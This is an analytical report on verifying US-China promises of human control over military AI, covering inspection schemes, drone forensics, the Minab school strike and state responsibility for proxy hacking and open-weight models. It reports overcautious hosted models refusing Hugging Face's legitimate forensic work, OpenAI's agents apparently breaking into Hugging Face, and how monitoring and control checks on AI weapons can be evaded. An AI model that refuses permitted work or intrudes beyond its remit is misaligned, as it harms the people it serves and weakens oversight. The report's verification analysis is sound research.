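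Gubrud and Altmann set a very strict standard for this case. The commander must hold fire unless he or she can tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, target recognition or even preprocessing of raw sensor data. The operator must take one unmistakable action to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the Pentagon's rules for requiring an operator to "select" targets without making clear whether saying "go" would be enough. They would exempt some human-supervised defences against incoming missiles, because people react too slowly.

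This standard would make violations much easier to find. The record shows what was on the screen, so an inspector could find a violation if the commander relied on the software's markings, no matter how long the commander looked at them. But few armed forces would agree to it, because sorting sensor data is one of the main things they want the software to do. The human-control promise is easier to accept because it lets software advise, but the inspector must then judge how much thought the commander could give the decision in 20 seconds.

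### Inspecting what the software can command

In his report, Mittelsteadt instead asks whether a system contains AI and which of its functions that AI could control. He assumes that no state will open all of a weapon's software to inspectors, so he proposes opening only the parts that matter. In a drone, the part that releases weapons would be a "verification zone", which inspectors could read. The operating system and other secret parts would be "quarantine zones", where inspectors would assume that AI was present. They would then trace where an order to fire could come from, and the drone would fail the inspection if one could come from a quarantine zone.

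A short program called a checkpoint could control what other software sends to a weapon. One version would let navigation software send target coordinates but block any order to fire that did not come from a person. The checkpoint could be simple enough for an inspector to understand, unlike a drone's software as a whole. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, so armies would have to design new ones that allow it. The checkpoint would also accept an order from the control station even if a program there, rather than a person, had sent it.

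His other methods are simpler but cruder.

| Method | What the inspector does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inspection | Looks for AI chips in the part that releases weapons | Ordinary processors can run some AI, especially in small drones |
| Code hashing | Hashes the approved software and compares it with a later hash | A harmless update changes the hash too |
| Radiation monitoring | Fits a sensor that learns the electronics' normal emissions and reports new patterns | Wear, power lines and jamming can also change the emissions |

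The third method has some experimental support. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. He gives no false alarm rate, and even a low rate would matter with many drones. If inspectors checked 1,000 compliant drones a day and 1% of the checks gave a false alarm, they would have ten drones to investigate daily.

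In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie considered sealing a second processor into the same housing as an AI chip. This processor would either report on how the chip was being used or prevent it from breaking a rule. In a drone, the rule might be that a person has to approve any attack.

If a processor only reports, its reports could stop at any moment, for example on the first day of a war. The other side would notice and could stop its own reports, so the arrangement might last as long as both sides wanted it to. A processor that enforces the rule would give a firmer guarantee, unless the army replaced it with an unrestricted chip. Aarne and Petrie call this use "quite speculative". They leave open how to turn an arms control promise into a rule that a chip can check, and how a rival could confirm that the chip was properly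 connected without learning too much about the weapon. A chip also cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Each side would also have to trust that the chips contained no hidden weaknesses. One proposed solution is to fit two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. An army would then depend in battle on an enemy-made component that could shut down its drones. To catch faulty or doctored chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000. If a manufacturer included 1,000 doctored chips, testing at that rate would catch at least one about 63% of the time. The method suits data centres, which use huge numbers of chips, much better than weapons. An army that needed only 50 doctored chips for 50 drones would have about a 5% chance of being caught.

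### Headquarters and nuclear command

The promise of human control mostly concerns decisions made in a headquarters, where a program may draft the plan for an offensive and a general may sign it. A record of that decision could include the options the software offered, the intelligence behind them, any changes the general made and when she opened and signed the plan. There would be few such records, so a treaty organisation could ask about every major operation.

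An offensive, however, has no single missile release to compare with the order. It begins with many orders to many units, some of them spoken. Each unit could store the hash of the general's decision along with its own orders, and a unit that moved without the hash would need to explain why. If the general had made up her mind in a meeting the day before, her ten seconds at the screen would make the decision look hastier than it was. An hour spent studying the plan would look like careful deliberation, even if the software had offered her only three versions of the same attack and left out the option of waiting.

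These are among the most secret documents an army has. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the state could reveal selected details of a record, but with one hash for the whole file, an inspector couldn't check a part without seeing the rest. A standard solution in cryptography is to hash each part separately and then hash the list of hashes. The state could later prove when the general opened and signed the plan while keeping the plan itself secret. The inspector would learn how long the general had the plan open, but not whether the evidence justified her decision.

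For nuclear weapons, a record that inspectors open months after an attack has little value because it comes too late to prevent a war that software started. Records of exercises are also weak evidence, since a state can script them. A checkpoint would be more useful because inspectors could examine it before any attack. If they could confirm that launch orders can enter the system only from a console that people operate and that has no connection to other software, they would have evidence that no program could send one. But inspecting the launch network carries much the same danger as hacking into it, and the checkpoint would not stop a program from giving the leader a false warning.

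In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun (2026) calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and says that both countries should also consider AI's benefits. Sun proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps to find where the risks lie and which limits both sides could accept. With such a list, inspectors would at least know which connections to look for.

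### Whether either state would accept inspection

Sun writes that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes mutual transparency difficult in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust further complicate the dialogue. On military matters, he recommends that the two governments deepen the principles they already share rather than rush into technical cooperation. This is one scholar's view, but it fits China's earlier objection to American monitoring in the nuclear test ban talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, and neither account, as quoted, mentions inspection.

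American views are mixed. The commission that called such arms control unverifiable also proposed to "pursue technical means to verify compliance" with future agreements, so it treated verification as a problem that research might solve. A binding treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban after a debate in which verification was a major dispute. The National Academies later published two studies of the technical issues, and the United States still has not ratified the test ban. Altmann says opponents of arms control have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext, in which case a better method would not persuade them.

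States may never request intrusive inspections, even when they have joined a treaty that allows them. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request a challenge inspection of another member they suspect of violating it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025. OPCW staff cannot act in members' place, because only member states can start an investigation, as the director-general said in a speech published that October (OPCW, 2025).

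States have not requested challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention even when they suspected violations. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, when it bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukraine on the battlefield. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, which is a different procedure from a challenge inspection.

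Governments probably avoid demanding inspections because one that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser, and because the accused could demand one in return. They have preferred gentler methods. In March 2026, France and others asked for clarification of a suspected problem, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), and the OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Disuse has also left preparations incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported in November that the United States had not paid most of its 2026 contribution of about €17 million, and the director-general has warned that she may have to suspend some monitoring in 2027.

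A request for the record of one attack would be less intrusive than a visit to a chemical plant, so governments might make such requests more readily. A state could also refuse one more easily, by claiming that the war was still going on or that the file was lost. Altmann suggests a smaller first step that needs no treaty, in which states keep their records but deposit hashes of them with an intermediary both sides trust. A government facing a false accusation could then release a record and have the intermediary confirm that it dated from the time of the attack. A government with something to hide would withhold its record, and so would an honest one whose video revealed too much about its cameras.

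## Investigating an incident after the fact

An incident investigation starts from a known harm, such as a bombed school or a stopped water pump, and works back to what caused it and who was responsible. It is better at finding rare violations than continuous monitoring, which collects information before anyone knows whether something has gone wrong. Random checks of an army's records would probably miss a single attack that software decided on, but if that attack hits a school, the inspector knows which record to ask for.

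But investigators learn only about violations that somebody notices. An AI agent that enters a water company's network and waits there does no visible harm, so nobody starts an inquiry. If software launches and conducts an offensive without an obvious mistake, that may not prompt an inquiry either.

An investigation needs five things:

- A mandate, which is the authority to ask a particular question. Without one, nobody has to answer, and investigators with a narrow mandate may never ask what AI did.
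- Access to the site, the equipment and the people involved. Investigators who lack it have to rely on satellite images, videos and whatever others bring out.
- Preserved evidence. Rain, looters and repair crews destroy wreckage, and many computers delete old logs automatically.
- A chain of custody, which is a complete record of who has held each item since its collection. Any gap allows the accused to say that someone planted or altered the item.
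- A body that both sides accept. Otherwise a correct finding may convince only people who already believed it.

Gubrud and Altmann note that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions provide for inquiries into suspected violations. They want autonomous weapons to be subject to similar inquiries, which would use the sealed record of each attack. Nothing published about the Shenzhen understanding provides for an inquiry, and the US-China incident channel is for messages.

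Good access can make up for many other difficulties in an investigation. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done because OpenAI gave them access to its logs. An army accused of breaking a promise has much less reason to share its logs.

### What a captured drone can reveal

Arms control inspectors usually look for signs of weapons production, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons require special materials and skills. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that this approach works poorly for autonomous weapons, since a simple one needs only basic programming. He prefers to examine weapons after they have been used in combat. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed huge numbers of drones and lose many of them, which leaves many wrecks to examine.

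An examiner first identifies the drone's parts and where they came from, as the organisation Conflict Armament Research already does for many weapons. She then looks for any means of receiving commands and for chips designed to run AI. If the memory has survived, she copies the flight logs, images and video. Finally, she reverse-engineers the software to learn what it could do. Most of these checks can provide much stronger evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite.

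| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | Strong evidence that nobody controlled the drone in flight | A person may have entered fixed coordinates before take-off |
| A working radio | A person could have controlled it | Whether anyone did |
| An AI chip | Little | The chip may only have steered the drone towards a target that a person chose |
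| No AI chip | Strong evidence that the drone could not choose targets | Ordinary processors can run some AI |
| Software that can choose targets | The drone could have attacked on its own | Whether that mode was on |
| A logged command to attack | A person probably gave the order | What the person knew, and whether the log is genuine |

Suppose that 95% of drones able to choose their own targets have an AI chip, as do 60% of other drones. An examiner who initially put the chance that a drone had this ability at 50% would raise her estimate to only about 61% if she found a chip, and lower it to about 11% if she found none.

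The first row of the table also needs careful interpretation, because a drone without a radio may still have had a pilot. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin glass fibre that carries the operator's commands, so the examiner would have to look for a fibre spool.

Kallenborn acknowledges that forensics is unlikely to solve the whole problem. Examiners often have reference copies of the memory and software of commercial drones, but not of military ones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A drone that dives into its target and explodes also leaves little to examine. One that ran out of power or was brought down by jamming may be nearly intact, but it may never have attacked anyone. Examining it can show what that model of drone can do, but not what another drone of the same model did.

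The chain of custody is a weak point too, because the army that captures a drone is usually the enemy of the army that launched it. If autonomy is only a setting, the captors could change it before calling the inspectors. A neutral witness could reduce suspicion of tampering by copying the drone's memory at the crash site, but soldiers under fire rarely have such a witness with them.

Even from an intact drone with a complete log, investigators would learn little about who or what had launched a major operation. A general could have ordered an offensive in which every drone chose its own targets, and soldiers could have flown every drone by hand in an offensive that a program had ordered.

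### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In late May and early June 2021, several publications suggested that a machine might have hunted people on its own for the first time. Their source was a report issued that March by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). It described the retreat of forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had attacked Tripoli, after Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive in March 2020. Turkey supplied the government with weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by analysing images from its camera.

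The panel reported that armed drones, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2, or other loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until they find a target) had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

The first statement lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or", so it does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. The second describes what the drones could do without a data link, but does not specify whether the link was off when they attacked. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, also pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

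The panel published little evidence on this point. Its table of arms deliveries lists the Kargu-2 as a transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, and refers to a one-page infographic. The panel gathered much more evidence that ships had carried weapons. The cargo ship Bana left the Turkish port of Mersin in January 2020 with Tunisia as its declared destination, then switched off its tracking signal for more than two and a half days. The panel obtained a receipt for fuel delivered to the ship in Tripoli, written testimony from three crew members, and photographs of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board.

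The difference probably reflects the panel's mandate, which included investigating violations of the arms embargo on Libya. Delivering a Kargu-2 violated the embargo whether or not an operator flew it, so the panel did not need to prove how it was used.

Outside experts read the passage differently. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, reproduces a Verge article quoting two of them. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to say which weapon caused which casualties.

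The drone's manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency also denied it, though he acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use such technology. Both had an interest in denying it, but the panel had not shown that the drone attacked autonomously.

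To show that an autonomous drone attacked a particular victim, an investigator would need the wreck, a flight log from the moment of the attack, a way to match the drone to the victim, and an agreed definition of "autonomous". Existing weapons are already classified in different ways. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive at any radar it detects without further orders. Its manufacturer calls it autonomous, but some experts would call it merely automated.

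### Two findings against an unwilling state

International investigators have made serious findings without the accused state's help. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team to conduct a criminal inquiry. Separatists backed by Russia held the crash site, and Dutch teams could not start removing the wreckage until November. In 2015 Russia vetoed a UN tribunal for the case.

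Investigators nevertheless identified the weapon from physical evidence. They found small, bow-tie-shaped steel fragments in the wreckage and in the bodies of the cockpit crew. That shape pointed to a warhead carried by the Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. Even the missile's Russian manufacturer accepted that a Buk had hit the aircraft, though it disputed the launch site. Members of the public had photographed and filmed a Buk launcher on the road, and in 2018 the team matched its markings and damage to a launcher in a convoy of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

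Intercepted telephone calls helped connect people to the launcher. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder and acquitted a fourth. Russia still denied responsibility. The team suspended its work three months later, more than eight years after the attack, without establishing who had crewed the launcher or why they had fired.

The second case concerns chemical attacks in Syria. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of an earlier inquiry, so in June 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Syria refused to deal with the resulting Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with the nerve agent sarin and once with chlorine. "Reasonable grounds" is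 a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

The team had bomb fragments, witnesses, flight information and chemical samples. Sarin contains by-products that depend on the production method. Syria had declared and given up its chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, so the OPCW knew the chemical makeup of Syrian ingredients and could compare them with the samples. The comparison also helped with chain of custody, because anyone handing over a false sample to frame Syria would have needed sarin with the right by-products.

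An investigator could use many of the same methods to examine a suspicious attack involving AI, but could not use them to answer the most important question.

| Question | MH17 | Ltamenah | An attack launched by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | Warhead fragments | Sarin, chlorine and bomb parts | The same kinds of fragments as in any attack |
| Whose weapon was it? | Pictures of the launcher | By-products, aircraft and bomb type | Parts, flight paths and intercepted signals |
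| Who or what decided? | Not established for the crew | Inferred from how the Syrian forces worked | The state's records and witnesses |

Investigators in both cases could hold a state or its agents responsible without fully explaining the decision to attack. The OPCW team reasoned that such attacks would have needed orders from senior Syrian commanders, and a court could convict men for supplying a missile that someone else fired. An alleged violation of the human-control promise, however, concerns how the decision was made. The bow-tie fragments could not have shown this, because they would have looked the same if the Buk launcher had selected targets automatically.

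Software also leaves no equivalent of the sarin by-products at the site of an attack. Copies of an open-weight model are identical whoever runs them, so a recovered copy would not show who had used it. An investigator could compare the software used in an attack with a state's targeting software only if the state had declared that software in advance and a copy had survived the attack.

### The school in Minab

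An important recent test case for such an inquiry is a US strike on a school in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157 to at least 175, most of them children.

In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target. "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" they asked, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). They named the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets and weapons. Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier.

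Outsiders could establish that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) used satellite images to track changes to the walls, gates and paintwork over several years. A wall separated the school from the base by 2016, and an image from December 2025 showed people in front of the building. Reuters found that the school had its own website. This is good evidence that the United States could have known the building was a school, but it does not show what an American officer saw on screen.

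Public knowledge of the screen comes mainly from leaks. Bloomberg, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, reported that faulty intelligence, old images and heavy reliance on AI contributed to the Minab school strike. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database still listed the place as a military site.

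Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A person could still have chosen it. The recommendation may also be weak evidence about the quality of the AI, since even a perfect program would rank a school as a base if its data listed the school as one. Military Times cited a figure of roughly 60% for how often Maven identifies objects correctly, but the reported mistake at Minab was in the record of the building's use.

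Officials thought that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If both accounts are right, those staff relied on the software for a check that its maker did not think it performed. Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Their view fits the same facts, because people failed to update the database and chose to rely on the software.

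The Pentagon has the database entry, the software's records and the officers who approved the strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers again demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

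In a separate investigation, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission did not need to determine what Maven had done, because the law on indiscriminate attacks applies whether a person or a program proposed the target. Its report is not binding.

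It is therefore well established that an American attack hit a working school. Leaks support the claim that AI helped select it, but there is no public evidence that software attacked the school without a person's approval. Admiral Cooper said that people made the final decisions, but he was describing Central Command's general practice. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, but he was giving an opinion.

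The human-control promise would not have covered the choice of this target, since the Trump administration had ordered the campaign. A stricter promise of human control over every strike might have covered it, but a record of an officer's approval would not have proved compliance. The officer's information was apparently years out of date, and officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, but many officers worked in parallel, so only the approval records could show how long anyone spent on the school.

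## Denial through proxies and open-weight models

A state has deniability when it can deny an accusation and nobody can prove the denial false. The doubt may be about who carried out the act, as when a government's own hackers pose as criminals, or about whether a state is responsible for the people known to have done it. A government that uses a proxy, such as a private hacking company, can rely on the second kind of doubt even after investigators have identified the company, its staff and its servers.

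### When a state is answerable for others

The main guide to the law is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of the text as a statement of existing law. The articles make a state responsible for several kinds of conduct:

- State organs: A state answers for its ministries, armed forces and police, even when an official disobeys orders. The United States could not have escaped responsibility for the CIA researchers who kept biological toxins by pointing out that they had defied Nixon.
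- Instructions or control: A state answers for private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state.
- Adoption: A state answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and prolonged it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1980 that this had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

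Courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for a proxy's acts. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ condemned this support in 1986 but held that it did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

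In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under this test, a state controls an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its operations in general, even if it does not order each one. The ICJ declined to use this test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so an accuser must prove effective control to win at the ICJ.

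Suppose a ministry pays a hacking company for each dataset the company steals. Whether the state is responsible depends on what else the ministry did.

| What the ministry did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target and ordered the theft | Responsible, because the company acted on instructions | Responsible, for the same reason |
| Supplied tools and helped plan the year's hacking, but did not know about this theft | Probably not responsible | Probably responsible, if the test extends from armed groups to companies |
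| Bought the data after the company had chosen the target itself | Not responsible for the theft | Probably not responsible |

A standing offer is harder to classify. If the ministry will pay for the network plans of any foreign utility, the company has a reason to steal them, but the ministry can say it didn't order any particular theft. A secret purchase is also unlikely to count as adoption, because the state has acknowledged nothing. Paying by the dataset therefore suits a government that wants the data but doesn't want to be held responsible for the theft.

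Two governments can agree on a broader rule than the general law provides. In their 2015 promise on commercial hacking, Obama and Xi also agreed not to "knowingly support" theft by others. The infrastructure promise could likewise forbid a state from paying for an AI-run intrusion or buying its results. Investigators would then have to find a contract or a payment, which is easier than proving that an official directed the attack.

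AI does not change these rules much. A program is not a legal person, so responsibility depends on who deployed it and for whom. Publishing a model does not count as instructing anyone to carry out an attack.

### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 someone published several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. The files, which included contracts, sales material and staff chats, described work for Chinese police and state security offices. Employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which suggested that the files were genuine.

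A year later the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including employees of the "ostensibly private" company i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The indictment alleges that i-Soon hacked email accounts, phones, servers and websites from about 2016 to 2023 at the direction of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security. The ministries allegedly used contractors to hide their involvement.

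According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), the Ministry of Public Security sometimes chose the targets, and prosecutors charged the two officers with assigning some of them. At other times the hackers acted on their own initiative, then tried to sell the stolen information to the government. I-Soon's fee was roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

If the allegations are true, China is responsible for the thefts that its officers ordered but, under the effective control test, probably not for those that i-Soon carried out hoping to sell what it stole. A victim could not tell which kind of theft it had suffered, because i-Soon would have used the same tools for both. Only the messages between officers and contractors could show which thefts were ordered. The indictment has not been tested at trial, and it may not be independent of the leaked files, because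 outsiders cannot tell how far it relies on them.

A more recent case documents such a link in another way. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a US advisory, describes a group that belongs to a company in Nanjing. The company had business relationships with state security units, and its hackers included former soldiers. They also ran a network for disguising internet traffic, and distinctive browser details showed that Chinese government personnel in four places had used it alongside the group's own staff. The group's paying clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, according to the Justice Department's announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*.

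QTFY targeted an American water district in February 2026, so the case nearly falls under the infrastructure promise. But its scanning system drew on a database of more than 200 ready-made exploits, and *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says human engineers built the system before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent. The United States could document a connection between QTFY and the Chinese state and still have no case under a promise about AI.

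### Proxies of other states

The ICJ's leading judgment on proxies concerned those used by the United States, but Russia has also used proxies, including for hacking. In 2017 the United States charged two Russian intelligence officers with hiring criminals to break into Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, a Canadian, pleaded guilty, but his lawyers said he had not known he was working for Russian agents, and a proxy who doesn't know which state he is working for can't identify it even if he confesses.

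On 11 October 2026 hackers changed the temperature settings of commercial refrigerators across France, and some of the machines caught fire. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and said it worked through front groups that posed as vigilantes. KIOS's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that Iran called the allegations baseless. If France is right, no control test is needed, because the "vigilantes" were a state organ under another name.

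A state can plausibly pass off its own hackers as volunteers because real volunteers exist. ABC News' *Iranian-backed hackers go to work after US strikes* reported that the security company Trustwave had identified more than 60 pro-Iranian hacker groups, some with ties to military or intelligence agencies and others entirely independent. A boast from one of these groups is therefore little evidence of whether Tehran was involved.

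Even files from a hacker's computer may leave both doubts open. In 2025 other hackers published data from an operator who had attacked South Korean and Taiwanese networks. Researchers linked the operator to North Korea, but DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) found Chinese-language tools, Chinese infrastructure and possibly Chinese logistical support.

### What a private copy hides

Open-weight models may make denial easier for two reasons. Someone who runs a private copy needs no account with the developer, so the developer has no prompts, payment details or internet address to hand over. And because anyone can download the same file, investigators cannot tell who used a model just by identifying it.

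*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, notes that no central source fully records where such models are used. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that neither the developer nor its regulator can track the files once people have modified them and passed them on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that users can rename a model and build it into other products, so investigators may not recognise it.

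When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no log of how they use it. This happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American hosted models refused some of its requests because they misclassified the analysis as an attack, so the company switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and ran it on its own machines. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that none of the attacker's data left Hugging Face's systems. If the attackers had run GLM 5.2 the same way, Z.ai would have had no record of that either.

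But many people who use an open-weight model don't run it themselves, and what they leave behind depends on how they reach it.

| How the attacker uses the model | Who could have the prompts and answers | Other possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | The developer | Account and payment details |
| Through a reseller or another host | The reseller or host, and perhaps the developer | Account and payment details |
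| On rented servers | The attacker | The cloud company's record of who rented them |
| On the attacker's own machines | The attacker | Perhaps a record of who bought the chips |

Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace because Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. This complaint concerns the first row of the table. Beijing could fix the problem by requiring its companies to report such use, but it could do nothing about copies of their models that foreigners run on their own machines.

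A developer that supplies a private copy of a closed model, as American companies do for the US armed forces, may also have no log of its use. But if investigators recognised such a model in an attack, they would have a short list of suspects, whereas an open-weight model has users around the world.

Suppose investigators think it 20% likely that the Chinese state was behind a break-in at an American water company. They then manage to establish that the intruder used a private copy of a DeepSeek model. If Chinese state hackers would use a Chinese open-weight model in 70% of such attacks, and other attackers would in 45%, the discovery would raise the probability that the Chinese state was responsible only to 28%.

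The 45% figure is invented, but Chinese models are popular abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers' open models made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. An American agency could also choose DeepSeek to attack a Chinese utility because China would then be less likely to suspect the agency.

The missing log is a bigger problem when investigators need to show what AI did. In the earlier example of the Chinese water company, a developer's log could have settled whether AI ran the intrusion. If the intruder had used a private copy of a model, the investigators would still put the probability of an American violation at 32%, unless the intruder left other traces.

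### American claims about Chinese models

Bessent made his most specific claim on 12 November 2026, a week before the Shenzhen meeting. He said of the attack on French refrigerators, "That was a Chinese model", and described it as "the Iranians using a Chinese model" (The Straits Times, *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*). The report of his speech includes no evidence for this.

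The French evidence, as Reuters described it, also does not support the claim. It consisted of the servers used in the sabotage, a pattern that matched the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Security experts thought the attack had been easy, and some of the refrigeration controllers were obsolete or ran outdated software, so the hackers may not have needed AI. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor who objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The article appeared in Chinese state media, which have an interest in the matter, but the objection is correct. Bessent may have had secret intelligence. Even if he was right about the model, Iran would still be responsible for the attack.

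The House committee's report, released the day after the Shenzhen meeting, cited a better-documented case. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks with ARTEX, an AI hacking tool developed in China. Researchers found configuration files and records of AI sessions in folders the attacker had left open on the internet. ARTEX relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*.

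This is good evidence that the attacker used a Chinese model, but there is no comparable evidence of a link to the Chinese state. The security company CrowdStrike judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike inferred the attacker's language from ARTEX and prompts written in Chinese. The same files showed that the attacker had also used two American products, the model Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code.

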